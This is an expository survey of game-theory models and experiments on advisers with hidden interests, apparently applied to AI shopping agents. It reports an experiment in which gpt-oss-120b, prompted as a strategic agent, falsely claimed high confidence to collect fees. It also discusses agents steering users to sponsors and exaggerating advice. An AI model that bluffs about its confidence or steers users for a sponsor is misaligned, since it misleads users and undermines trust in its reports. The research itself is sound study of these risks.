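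Users are less likely to discover an adviser's hidden interest when the adviser can make honest mistakes. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) studied a version of Sobel's game in which the adviser has imperfect information. Users may then take a lie that turns out badly for a mistake, so the adviser loses only part of its credibility. The adviser alternates between telling the truth to build its reputation and lying to exploit it. In a related game, a biased adviser lies most when its reputation is very high or very low, because one report then changes its reputation little, and builds its reputation when users are undecided.

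### Why a loyal adviser may also distort its advice

Sobel assumes that loyal advisers tell the truth, as do Bénabou and Laroque. Morris (2001) drops that assumption in *Political Correctness* and finds that a loyal adviser may lie to avoid looking biased.

In Morris's model there are two possible facts, such as whether the sponsor's washing machine or a rival's is better for the user. Suppose each is equally likely, the agent's own assessment is right 75% of the time, and the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is loyal. If a loyal agent reports its assessment truthfully and a steering agent always recommends the sponsor's machine, Bayes' rule gives these beliefs afterwards:

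| Agent recommends | Better machine | User's belief that the agent is loyal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor's | Sponsor's | 43% |
| Sponsor's | Rival's | 20% |
| Rival's | Either | 100% |

A loyal agent that correctly recommends the sponsor's machine still loses trust, because a steering agent would have been even more likely to recommend it. The loyal agent would gain trust by recommending the rival's machine, even if that machine was worse. If the agent recommends the sponsor's product at the next purchase, a user who is sure it is loyal will see a 75% chance that the product is better, but a user who sees only a 43% chance that the agent is loyal will put it at 57%. So an agent that cares only about the user's welfare may give bad advice now so that the user will believe it later.

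When loyal agents avoid the sponsor's machine, the advice can become completely uninformative. The more often they avoid it, the more suspicious it looks to recommend it. Steering agents then avoid it too, and recommending the rival's machine stops being evidence of loyalty. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough compared with the current one, the agent conveys no information about the current one. This also complicates judging agents by which brands their errors favour, because doing so gives loyal agents a reason to avoid the sponsor's brand even when it is best.

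Morris identifies three effects of letting users learn about advisers from past advice. Two help the user: biased advisers behave better, and users find out who is biased. The third hurts the user, because loyal advisers distort their advice. Any of the three can be the largest. When the current decision matters more than the later one, there is an equilibrium in which loyal advisers tell the truth. The distortion is therefore most likely in small purchases, where biased agents also have the most reason to behave well, so users may learn little about either kind of agent from a record of small purchases.

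The result depends on the user knowing which way a disloyal agent would lean. If the agent might be biased towards either machine, recommending the sponsor's machine needn't count against it, and in the two-option version a loyal agent can tell the truth. An agent that values honesty for its own sake, as well as the user's welfare, is also more likely to stand out from the biased ones. Developers can at least try to train agents to value honesty in this way.

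### Why good reputations fade

An agent with an excellent reputation has little reason to avoid a single lapse. Suppose again that loyal agents give good advice 90% of the time and steering agents 70%. When the user is undecided, a good outcome raises the chance that the agent is loyal from 50% to 56%, and a bad one lowers it to 25%. Steering makes a bad outcome 20 percentage points more likely, so it lowers the user's trust by about 6 points on average. When the odds of loyalty are already 105 to 1, a bad outcome lowers the chance only from 99.1% to 97.2%, and steering lowers trust by an average of 0.4 points.

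Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that such lapses eventually add up. In their model, a long-lived seller faces a series of buyers who each buy once and see a noisy record of past outcomes. Some sellers always provide good service, while opportunists do so only when it is profitable. In one example, an opportunist earns 2 from serving a trusting buyer well and 3 from serving the buyer badly. If buyers know it will serve them badly, they stop trusting it and it earns 1.

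At first, the possibility that the seller is committed to good service protects buyers. A patient opportunist can average close to 2 by imitating a committed seller, but it must cut corners at least some of the time. If it were certain to serve the next buyer well, both kinds of seller would produce the same pattern of outcomes. Buyers would then learn nothing from a bad outcome, so the opportunist could cut corners without hurting its reputation. Because it does sometimes cut corners, outcomes keep providing evidence about which kind of seller it is, and buyers eventually find out.

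The proof assumes that buyers could work out the seller's behavior from enough outcomes. That isn't true of credence goods, where an opportunist might never be exposed. It also assumes that the seller's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some process that keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty, such as changes in the seller's type. AI agents change in this way because their operators keep updating them. Updates make old track records less useful, but they may also give an agent a reason to keep showing that it can be trusted.

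### The Confidence Game

Agents often say how confident they are, and users rely on this when deciding whether to delegate a task. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an agent that collects a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The game has two rounds, and each goes like this:

1. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard, and so how likely it is to succeed.
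2. The agent reports high or low confidence.
3. The user either pays the fee and delegates, or does the task personally, which takes more effort but always works.
4. If the user delegates, they see whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise they see no outcome.

The agent has a reputation for both honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. An able agent finds more of its tasks easy than a less able one does. The user starts with beliefs about both traits.

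Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it personally takes effort worth 6, and the agent's fee is 2. The agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Doing the task personally leaves the user with 4, and delegating leaves 10 × (chance of success) − 2, so the user should delegate when the chance of success is above 60%.

A user who knows that strategic agents always report high confidence can decide with what Arghal and colleagues call the *trust index*. It is the odds that a high report comes from an easy task and not from a bluff on a hard one. When beliefs about honesty and ability are independent, it is:

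trust index = mean ability ÷ [(1 − chance of honesty) × (1 − mean ability)]

Here, mean ability is the share of tasks the user expects to be easy for the agent. The user should act on high reports if the index is at least (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.33. Two users with different beliefs would do different things:

| | First user | Second user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of honesty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
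| Easy tasks out of 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Bluffs on hard tasks | 20 | 54 |
| Trust index | 3 | 0.74 |
| Success rate after a high report | 72.5% | 49.8% |
| Best decision | Delegate after a high report | Never delegate |

Ability can make up for a lack of honesty. When mean ability is above 57%, the index exceeds 1.33 even if every agent is strategic, although the report then gives the user no information. With a mean ability of 40%, the user needs to believe that at least half of agents are honest.

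Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium, in either round. If users expected honest reports, a strategic agent would gain by lying. It could give a high report on a hard task and collect the fee, and if it failed, users would blame bad luck rather than doubt its honesty.

In the first round, the agent weighs today's fee against its reputation. Suppose the first user thinks the agent is equally likely to find 90% or 30% of tasks easy, and expects strategic agents to bluff whenever a task is hard. If the agent reports high confidence and succeeds, the chance that it is the more able type rises from 50% to 71%, but the chance that it is honest falls from 50% to 47%, because strategic agents report high confidence more often. The index rises to 4.5. If it fails instead, the chance that it is honest falls to 14% and the index to 0.98, and the user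 won't delegate in the second round.

When a task is hard, this agent can bluff and earn the fee now, but it then has only a 20% chance of keeping the user's trust. It can instead report low confidence and forgo the fee. The user then doesn't delegate, sees no failure, and concludes that the agent is honest, because the user expects only honest agents to report low confidence. Bluffing every time is worthwhile if today's fee matters to the agent more than 0.8 times as much as the next one. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks.

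Such an agent's patience changes how often the user forgives a failure, but not how often the agent bluffs. If the user would still trust the agent after one failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. If the user would instead stop trusting the agent after any high report, even a successful one, the agent bluffs on every hard task only if it values today's fee more than the next one.

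Agents can also under-report by claiming low confidence on easy tasks. This benefits them only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so under-reporting can occur in equilibrium only when the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. It also occurs alongside bluffing on some hard tasks. Over-reporting doesn't require such unusual beliefs and is the more obvious danger for users.

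### Putting a language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it that it was a strategic, high-ability agent, and told it the true chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%. It had to maximize its fees over two rounds with a user who follows Bayes' rule. The experiment covered 100 combinations of user beliefs and agent patience, with about 4,000 responses in all. (With its payoffs and success rates, the threshold for the trust index was 1.8.)

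The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably pass. Since it had been told the odds, poor self-knowledge can't explain the false reports. But it had also been told to maximize fees and that a strategic agent's reports need not be true, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would bluff without those instructions. The rate of bluffing also varied widely with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions.

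When today's fee carried the most weight and the user was willing to act on high reports, the theory predicts that the agent should always bluff, but the model did so only 72% of the time on average. This seems to be because it underestimated users' trust, not because it was reluctant to bluff. When its own payoff estimates favoured one report, it chose that report in 95% of cases. But in cases where the user was certain to act on a high report, it put the chance of that at only 68% on average. A model that predicted users' behaviour more accurately might therefore bluff more.

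In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Its average confidence rose from 82% outside the game to 86% inside it, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The gap between its confidence on right and wrong answers also halved. When it reported confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

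Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much users would lose over two rounds because of the bluffing in the first test. A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained, which scepticism could not recover. A user who understood how the agent reports, and had accurate beliefs about the mix of agents, could avoid bad bets but would still lose about 48% of the gains, because they couldn't tell which tasks were easy.

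If every agent is strategic, a trusting user does worse than someone with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. Above 73%, the trusting user also does better than a user who understands the bluffing but underestimates how many agents are able, and so turns down too much good help. These figures depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. The researchers measured the model's behavior only in the first round and assumed that it would always bluff in the second. They also assumed that the user never delegates just to learn about the agent, though a user with many tasks ahead might do so.

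### How people play these games

Laboratory experiments suggest that people are more honest, and more trusting, than equilibrium predicts. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), a sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the sender's number. The sender wanted the receiver's choice to be higher than that number by 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, depending on the treatment.

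The theory predicts that messages become less informative as the bias grows. With a bias of 0.5, the sender should reveal the number exactly, and with a bias of 4, the messages should carry no information. Messages did become less informative, but even with a bias of 4 they carried some information, and receivers' choices followed them. When the message was 5, for example, the true number was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in 29%, and the average was 3.25. Senders who saw a 1 and wanted the receiver to choose 5 often said 5, while others told the truth.

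The messages were therefore useful to a receiver who knew how to discount them. By the game's payoff formula, a receiver who believed the message 5 would earn about 70 points on average, while one who responded to it by choosing 3 would earn about 80. A receiver who ignored the messages and always chose 5 would average about 72 over all the numbers. Some receivers took messages at face value, and Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning in a 31-round session.

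Average earnings were nevertheless close to what the theory predicts. Cai and Wang attribute this to differences in players' sophistication. Some trusting receivers met honest senders and did well, while others met liars and did badly, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If users of AI agents are similarly mixed, average results could look fine while the most trusting users of disloyal agents lose a lot.

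Whether AI agents would be as honest as human senders depends on why people are so honest. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tested whether people simply dislike lying. In one of its games, the sender privately saw blue or green and would benefit from claiming blue in either case. In equilibrium, the receiver ignores the message and takes a safe option worth 50, although honest messages would be worth 80 to the receiver. Participants played in teams of two, and their discussions showed what they expected of their opponents.

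Senders again revealed more than equilibrium predicts, but most who told the truth were choosing what would earn them the most if their beliefs about the receiver were right. Their honesty in a separate task, where they reported to the experimenter and had no opponent, was a poor predictor of their honesty in the game. Concern for the other player's earnings had no detectable effect. If Lafky and colleagues are right, much of the honesty in these games depends on what senders believe about receivers, just as gpt-oss-120b's restraint apparently did. An operator with data on how millions of users respond to advice would have less reason to hold back.

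Overcommunication may also be weaker in simpler games. Hsieh and Wang found it when they replicated this kind of experiment, but play came closer to equilibrium in a simplified version with only three possible numbers, where more senders reasoned a step further ahead. Most of these experiments also restrict senders to stating a number or something equally literal, as *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* points out, whereas an AI agent can also explain, flatter and answer objections.

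## Whether consulting several advisers reveals the truth

A user who can't judge one agent's loyalty can consult another. The washing machine buyer in the opening example already has answers from a general assistant, a retailer and a bank, and each company has some reason to point out when the others' advice is a sales pitch. Whether this rivalry reveals the truth depends mostly on the direction of each agent's bias and how much the user knows about those biases.

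Users are most likely to learn the truth when agents can withhold facts but can't fake them, the case that Milgrom and Roberts study in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. Suppose a retailer's agent has the repair record of every machine it sells. A shopper who knows that these records exist can assume that any missing record is terrible. The agent then does better by showing every record except the very worst. A shopper this sophisticated and well informed may not need competing agents to learn the truth, but Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally sufficient when the shopper is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

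Competing advisers can make up for a shopper's ignorance if, whatever the facts are, at least one adviser has an incentive to disclose them. Gentzkow and Kamenica give this as the condition for full revelation in Milgrom and Roberts's 1986 paper. For example, one manufacturer's agent would volunteer a rival product's bad repair record. But if every agent on the market earns money from five-year warranties, none has a reason to mention that the warranties rarely pay for themselves, and asking more agents wouldn't help.

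### Advice that nobody can verify

It is harder to keep advisers honest when their messages are cheap talk, because a rival can contradict a claim but can't disprove it. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the model with one biased adviser to two perfectly informed experts, whom the decision maker consults one after the other. With this setup, no equilibrium reveals everything. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and adding a round of rebuttal can make full revelation possible.

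In the earlier example, an agent had an incentive to get the user to spend $75 too much on a washing machine. Consulting a second agent with an incentive to get the user to spend $150 too much would add nothing useful, but consulting a budgeting app with an incentive to get the user to spend too little would help.

The user may do better by asking the two commission-earning agents separately and following the lower figure. If one agent gives the true figure, the other can't gain by exaggerating, because the user will ignore the higher number. But a shared exaggeration is just as stable. If both agents name a figure $75 too high, neither gains by going lower, and a user who trusts the lower figure overspends by $75. Agents built on the same model might settle on the same exaggeration without any agreement between their operators.

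Advice often covers more than one decision. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that several advisers can then reveal everything, even if each is badly biased. Say the buyer has to choose a machine and the length of a loan. The manufacturer's agent wants the buyer to choose an expensive machine but doesn't care about the loan, while the bank's agent wants a long loan but doesn't care about the machine. If the buyer follows the bank's agent on the machine and the manufacturer's agent on the loan, neither can gain by lying, because each controls only the choice it has no stake in.

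The construction also works when each agent is biased on both decisions, as long as their biases point in different directions and the buyer knows those directions. It can fail if the possible answers have a limited range, because two pieces of advice might together imply an answer outside that range, and an agent might benefit from causing that confusion.

### Two advisers in the laboratory

*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested Battaglini's idea on 249 students. In each round, a computer picked a point on each of two circles. Two advisers saw both points, and each recommended a point on each circle. A decision maker then chose a point on each circle and earned more the closer these choices were to the computer's points. Each adviser earned the most if the choices were off by about 60 degrees overall, in a direction that the decision maker could see on the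 screen.

The treatments differed essentially only in the direction of the biases. Efficiency is 0% if the decision maker does no better than with uninformative advice, and 100% if the choices are exactly right:

| First adviser's bias (circle 1, circle 2) | Second adviser's bias (circle 1, circle 2) | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77% |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 56% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 39% |

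Decision makers got 58 of 240 decisions exactly right in the easiest treatment, where they only had to follow the unbiased adviser on each circle. They got 1 of 665 exactly right in the other two treatments combined.

In principle, the decision maker could work out the truth in the hardest treatment too. Suppose the true point is at 100° on both circles. The first adviser recommends 70° and 130°, and the second recommends 145° on both. On circle 1 they exaggerate in opposite directions, so the 75° gap between their recommendations is the sum of their exaggerations. On circle 2 they exaggerate in the same direction, so the 15° gap is the difference. The exaggerations must then be 30° and 45°, and correcting for them gives 100° on both circles.

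The advisers mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own biases, so this kind of reasoning would have helped. Participants, however, treated the circles as two separate problems. They responded fairly sensibly within each one, for example by adjusting their choice when both advisers pushed the same way, but the gap on the other circle had almost no effect on them. Vespa and Wilson attribute at most half of the lost efficiency to noise in the advice.

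Real agents' interests often overlap only partly. A retailer and a bank, for example, both gain when a buyer takes an expensive machine on credit, but their interests differ on other matters. If people struggle to combine advice from such agents when they can see both biases on a screen, they will probably do worse when the biases are hidden.

### Competing persuaders

An adviser in a cheap talk model decides what to say after learning the facts. In models of *Bayesian persuasion*, the adviser instead commits in advance to a policy for what it will reveal, and the user knows the policy. An AI agent is similar in one respect, since the operator fixes the model and its instructions before the user asks anything.

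Users can have good reason to follow a single agent's advice and still choose no better than they would without it. Suppose a warranty is worth buying for 30% of shoppers, and an agent recommends it to all of them and to another 30% for whom it isn't worth buying. Its recommendations are right half the time, which is just enough for shoppers to follow them. Shoppers who follow the agent's advice make the right choice 70% of the time, the same as if they always declined the warranty.

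Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove that the user gains nothing from advice on any number of unrelated yes-or-no questions when the adviser wants as many yeses as possible. If the questions are related, the user can gain something, but never more than 50% over having no advice.

More persuaders can help because each can add to what the others reveal but can't withdraw any of it. They stop revealing information only when none of them wants to add more. As Yachbes and Tardos explain, Gentzkow and Kamenica identify conditions under which competing persuaders reveal at least as much as colluding ones would. Their model gives each persuader a wide choice of what to reveal, including information that depends on what the others reveal. But a shopping agent can't reveal a competitor's repair records if it has no access to them.

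### Misaligned agents whose biases cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend persuasion to conversations between one user and several AI agents. They don't require any agent to be loyal. They require only that some weighted average of the agents' interests comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is the value of action a to the user when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is its value to agent i. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error over all actions and facts. The set of all such weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the agents' interests.

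Their main example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model wants the patient to recover but also prefers its sponsor's drug. The numbers below are invented, with a bonus of 0.3 for the sponsor's drug:

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit to the patient | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value to company 1's model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value to company 2's model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
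| Value to company 3's model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of the three models | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The average is exactly 0.1 above the patient's benefit for every drug, so a constant of −0.1 removes the difference and ε is zero. Suppose the doctor is about to prescribe drug 2. If the doctor learned the truth and switched to drug 1, company 1's model would gain 0.4, company 2's would lose 0.2 and company 3's would gain 0.1. The average gain is 0.1, the same as the patient's. So whenever better information would help the patient, it must also help at least one of the models, which then has a reason to provide it.

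If company 3 doesn't offer a model, the biases no longer cancel. The best weighted average of the other two models is off by 0.075, because neither company has any special interest in drug 3.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results:

- If a perfectly loyal agent could lead the user to the best action, then the user does almost as well with the misaligned agents. In every equilibrium, the loss is at most 2ε. With company 3 missing, that is 0.15, or half of the sponsor's bonus.
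- A less sophisticated user can also do well. This user honestly reports an estimate for each option and usually, but not always, picks the one that looks best. The result requires that the user's information and the agents' information partly substitute for each other, so that having one makes the other less valuable.
- If the user evaluates all the agents in advance and then deals only with the best one, the loss compared with a perfectly loyal agent is again at most 2ε. This holds even if a loyal agent couldn't fully inform the user.

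The second guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. With five options whose values lie between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees a loss below 0.2 only after roughly 10²⁷ rounds, even if ε is zero. Real conversations could go much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

The agents also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and a right verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. The two lawyers' interests add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, which is the largest share at which the judge still acquits everyone called innocent.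 The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2, the same as from convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

Today's shopping agents may resemble these lawyers more than the agents in the theorems. An operator that doesn't know which other agents its users consult will design its own as if they consulted no others.

### Evidence for the convex hull

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of AI models come closer to a user's values than single models do. For ethical judgments, they had a language model rate 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated those ratings as the user's. They rephrased the prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect agents. The best weighted average had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single agent. For films, they used average human ratings as the user's values, and the reduction was about 71%. A simple average did worse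 than the best single agent on the film data, so users can't just give every agent the same weight.

They also compared people's survey answers with the opinions of nine language models. Again, the best combination of models came closer to a person's answers than the best single model. Finally, they simulated the game in which the user picks one of up to six agents. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second agent often brought a large improvement.

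These are reasonable tests of whether ordinary misalignment averages out. But most of the 100 agents either tried in different ways to give the user what the user wanted or favored particular film genres or schools of ethics, and none earned a commission. The researchers also chose the weights using the user's known ratings. That can show that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't give a shopper a way to find them.

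### What the user has to know

The first theorem assumes that the user knows each agent's *conversation rule*, meaning how it would respond at every point in a conversation. Collina and colleagues suggest that users know this indirectly, from which product they are using and how it has answered in the past. A hidden commission undermines both sources, because the product's name doesn't reveal the commission and users learn only slowly from past answers whether an agent is loyal.

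The third theorem needs less knowledge, but the user still has to rank the agents correctly. Competition works there because an agent the user has passed over can win the user by becoming more honest. If the user takes dozens of purchases to notice the change, the operator gives up its commissions now for a customer it may never win. For warranties and other credence goods, the user may never notice. An operator could also offer excellent advice during the evaluation and start steering the user afterwards. The theorems exclude this by assuming that operators can't change their agents' rules, and Collina and colleagues accept that models without this assumption may become more relevant as agents change over time.

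The argument that biases cancel out can also fail when agents earn commissions. In the drug example, a company gains from a prescription of its drug no matter which model recommended it, but an affiliate commission goes only to the agent that referred the sale. A shopping agent may therefore have nothing to gain from correcting another agent's bad advice if the user will buy elsewhere anyway.

### Advisers that expect a second opinion

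An adviser can also change its advice because it expects the user to check it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that wants the user to make a particular decision. The adviser can predict what the user's personal AI will recommend, for instance by asking the same AI, but doesn't know whether the user will consult it.

The user takes a weighted average of the available numbers. The user's prior estimate has a weight of 1. The numbers from the adviser and the personal AI are weighted by their *precisions*, which measure how accurate the user thinks each source is compared with the prior estimate. Suppose the adviser's target and the user's prior estimate are both 100, and the personal AI's number is 80. The adviser's precision is 1, the personal AI's is 2, and the user consults the personal AI half the time.

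If the adviser simply says 100, the decision is 100 without the personal AI and (100 + 100 + 2 × 80) ÷ 4 = 90 with it. The adviser can do better by exaggerating. When its target equals the user's prior estimate, its best advice is:

target + Δ × (target − personal AI's figure)

Δ = (1 + 1/r) × pt ÷ [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

Here r is the adviser's precision, p is the chance of consultation, and t is the personal AI's precision divided by the combined weight of the adviser and the prior estimate. In this case t = 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so Δ = 0.4 and the adviser reports 108. The decision is 104 without the personal AI and 92 with it. The adviser's expected squared error falls from 50 to 40.

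If the personal AI is right and the adviser's target serves a sponsor, the second opinion still helps the people who get one, but they end up at 92 instead of 90. Those who don't get one end up at 104 instead of 100, so other people's checking leaves them worse off.

The outcome is worse if everyone consults the personal AI. The adviser then says 140, and the decision is (100 + 140 + 160) ÷ 4 = 100. This is what the adviser wanted, so the second opinion has no effect. In this example, the adviser misses its target by the most when about two thirds of users consult the personal AI.

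The result depends on users taking the adviser's number at face value. Someone who expected 100 and heard 140 might well become suspicious, and the model also allows for a penalty for departing from a benchmark, which reduces the exaggeration. The adviser also can't offset an answer it can't predict, so a personal AI that uses information the adviser doesn't have is a better safeguard than a public chatbot whose answers the adviser can look up.

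Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment, the City Manager Game, in which 69 people forecast outcomes such as the number of applications for a city grant. They received scripted advice labelled as coming from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw both AIs' advice, they gave an estimated weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI's advice and 0.28 to the personal AI's in their final forecasts. At these weights, if the enterprise AI's target and the participant's first forecast were both 100, the enterprise AI would have to recommend about 115 to offset a recommendation of 80 from the personal AI.

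Many participants didn't get a second opinion when it took some effort. They got the personal AI's advice in 51% of the rounds that required typing a four-character code, but in only 20% of those that required typing ten characters in eight seconds. The codes got harder as the session went on, so fatigue may partly explain the drop. Twenty people didn't get the advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code, and three got it in all ten.

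In the last part of the game, the researchers sometimes adjusted the enterprise AI's advice so that it was as far from the true answer as the personal AI's advice, but on the opposite side. The average error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it. The 5.5-point difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15.4-point improvement to a 4.5-point worsening. The adjustment also favored accurate answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a sponsored adviser could steer people back to its own target.

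### When agents make the same mistakes

Averaging out agents' biases takes many agents, even if the biases are independent. In an appendix, Collina and colleagues calculate how many would be enough if each agent's interests matched the user's on average but varied randomly. With five options, ten possible states of the world and an ε of 0.1, their formula requires about 380 agents for a 95% guarantee. If the agents share some bias, adding more agents will not average it out.

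Agreement is also weaker evidence when agents share their information. Suppose one of two washing machines is better, each is equally likely to be that one, and each agent picks the better machine 75% of the time. If three independent agents pick the same machine, the odds that it is better are 3³, or 27 to 1. If all three always repeat the recommendation of the same product feed, the odds are only 3 to 1. A user who thinks there is a 50% chance of a shared feed should put the odds at about 4.4 to 1, so even suspecting a shared source removes most of the value of agreement.

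Agents can also share errors because they use the same underlying model. Several companies may build shopping agents on one language model, and those agents could all favor established brands. If equally accurate agents give numerical advice, such as how much to spend, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the advice of a hundred of them is still less accurate than averaging the advice of two equally accurate agents whose errors are independent.

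Advisers may also agree because the same sponsor pays them all, and competition between sellers can lead to this. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models sellers that compete to influence an adviser by paying commissions. Suppose a user asks agents from five competing companies which machine to buy, and one manufacturer can afford to pay up to $100 for each sale while its rival can afford up to $80. If the agents recommend whichever machine pays them more, the first manufacturer can win all five by offering slightly more than $80. The user then hears the same recommendation from every agent, and the rivalry between the manufacturers has only raised the commission.

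Five agents with separate owners can therefore amount to a single opinion. An agent funded by subscriptions would be a better check on them than a sixth agent paid by commission, provided it doesn't get its facts from the same paid feed.

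## Experiments on learning from experience which adviser to trust

To find an agent that nobody else is paying, a user may have to learn from experience which agents deserve trust. Most experiments on this kind of learning use the judge-advisor design, in which a participant (the judge) answers a question, sees advice, and then answers again. Researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as the adviser's accuracy or whether the judge finds out the right answer.

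For numerical answers, the usual measure is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that the US constitution was signed in 1760, the adviser says 1790, and the participant settles on 1769. The participant has moved 9 of the 30 years toward the advice, so the weight is 0.3. The right year is 1787, so the advice cut the participant's error from 27 years to 18. Averaging the two dates would have cut it to 12. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, so it misses cases where advice only makes people more confident.

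Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, ran three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. Participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. According to *Seeking advice*, a later study of how people gather opinions, this is the most consistent finding in the field, although averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's usually works best.

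People lose more accuracy by discounting advice when the adviser is better. If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 removes 42% of the judge's mean squared error, and the ideal weight of 0.5 removes 50%. But if the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, a weight of 0.3 removes only 49%, and the ideal weight of 0.8 removes 80%. Having more advisers doesn't solve the problem. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give others' opinions about the same combined weight whether there are two, four or eight of them.

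Discounting advice may still be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants also live outside the laboratory, where trusting too much can be very harmful. The calculations above assume that the adviser's errors are honest, but a user who suspects a hidden commission has a good reason to discount the advice.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of advisers quickly and revise them unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Some of this unevenness is rational under Bayes' rule. If loyal agents give good advice 90% of the time and steering agents 70%, one piece of bad advice outweighs four pieces of good advice.

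Advice can also affect how people judge outcomes. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) gave people a single piece of advice before they began learning from experience, and it kept influencing them afterwards. The best explanation was that people valued an outcome more highly when it came from the recommended option. This could make a steering agent harder to identify. If users saw a third of its bad outcomes as good, a learner using the 90% and 70% rates would need about 160 outcomes to identify it instead of 20.

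### Working out an adviser's changing motives

An adviser's motives can also change while people are learning about them. Behrens and colleagues introduced a task for studying this in 2008. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, a later study, describes the task's basic form. People choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, using recent outcomes to work out which colour is currently more likely to be rewarded, and the odds reverse from time to time. Behrens and colleagues added an adviser, so people also had to learn how good the advice was. They concluded that people learn about the adviser and the colours by the same kind of trial and error, keep track of the two separately, and combine what they have learned when they choose.

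Later work largely agrees. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found no detectable difference in how people adjusted to change when learning from advice and when learning from the cards. Pärnamets and Olsson (2020), in *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning*, had people choose between options that could give them electric shocks while a partner's gaze pointed to the harmful option or to a random one. The partners reappeared with new options, and the model that best explained people's choices learned separately which options were safe and which partners were reliable. A user who learns this way could apply what they learned about an agent while buying a vacuum cleaner to their next purchase, although the agent may behave differently when the user wants a loan.

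In Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, the adviser was a real person with a real reason to mislead. Sixteen pairs of young men sat facing each other for 192 rounds. In each round the player bet on blue or green, and a pie chart showed him the true odds, which were between 55% and 75% for the more likely colour. The adviser received a tip about the outcome that was right 80% of the time, and then held up a blue or green card. The player gained a point for each correct bet and lost one for each wrong or missed bet. Both men could earn a bonus that depended on the player's final score:

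| | 10-franc bonus | 20-franc bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | Score above 65 | Score above 115 |
| Adviser | Player's score between 95 and 110 | Player's score between 35 and 50 |

The adviser therefore did best by helping at first and then keeping the player's score between 35 and 50. If the score passed 50, the adviser had a reason to help again until it reached 95. Players knew that the adviser had incentives that might change, but not what they were.

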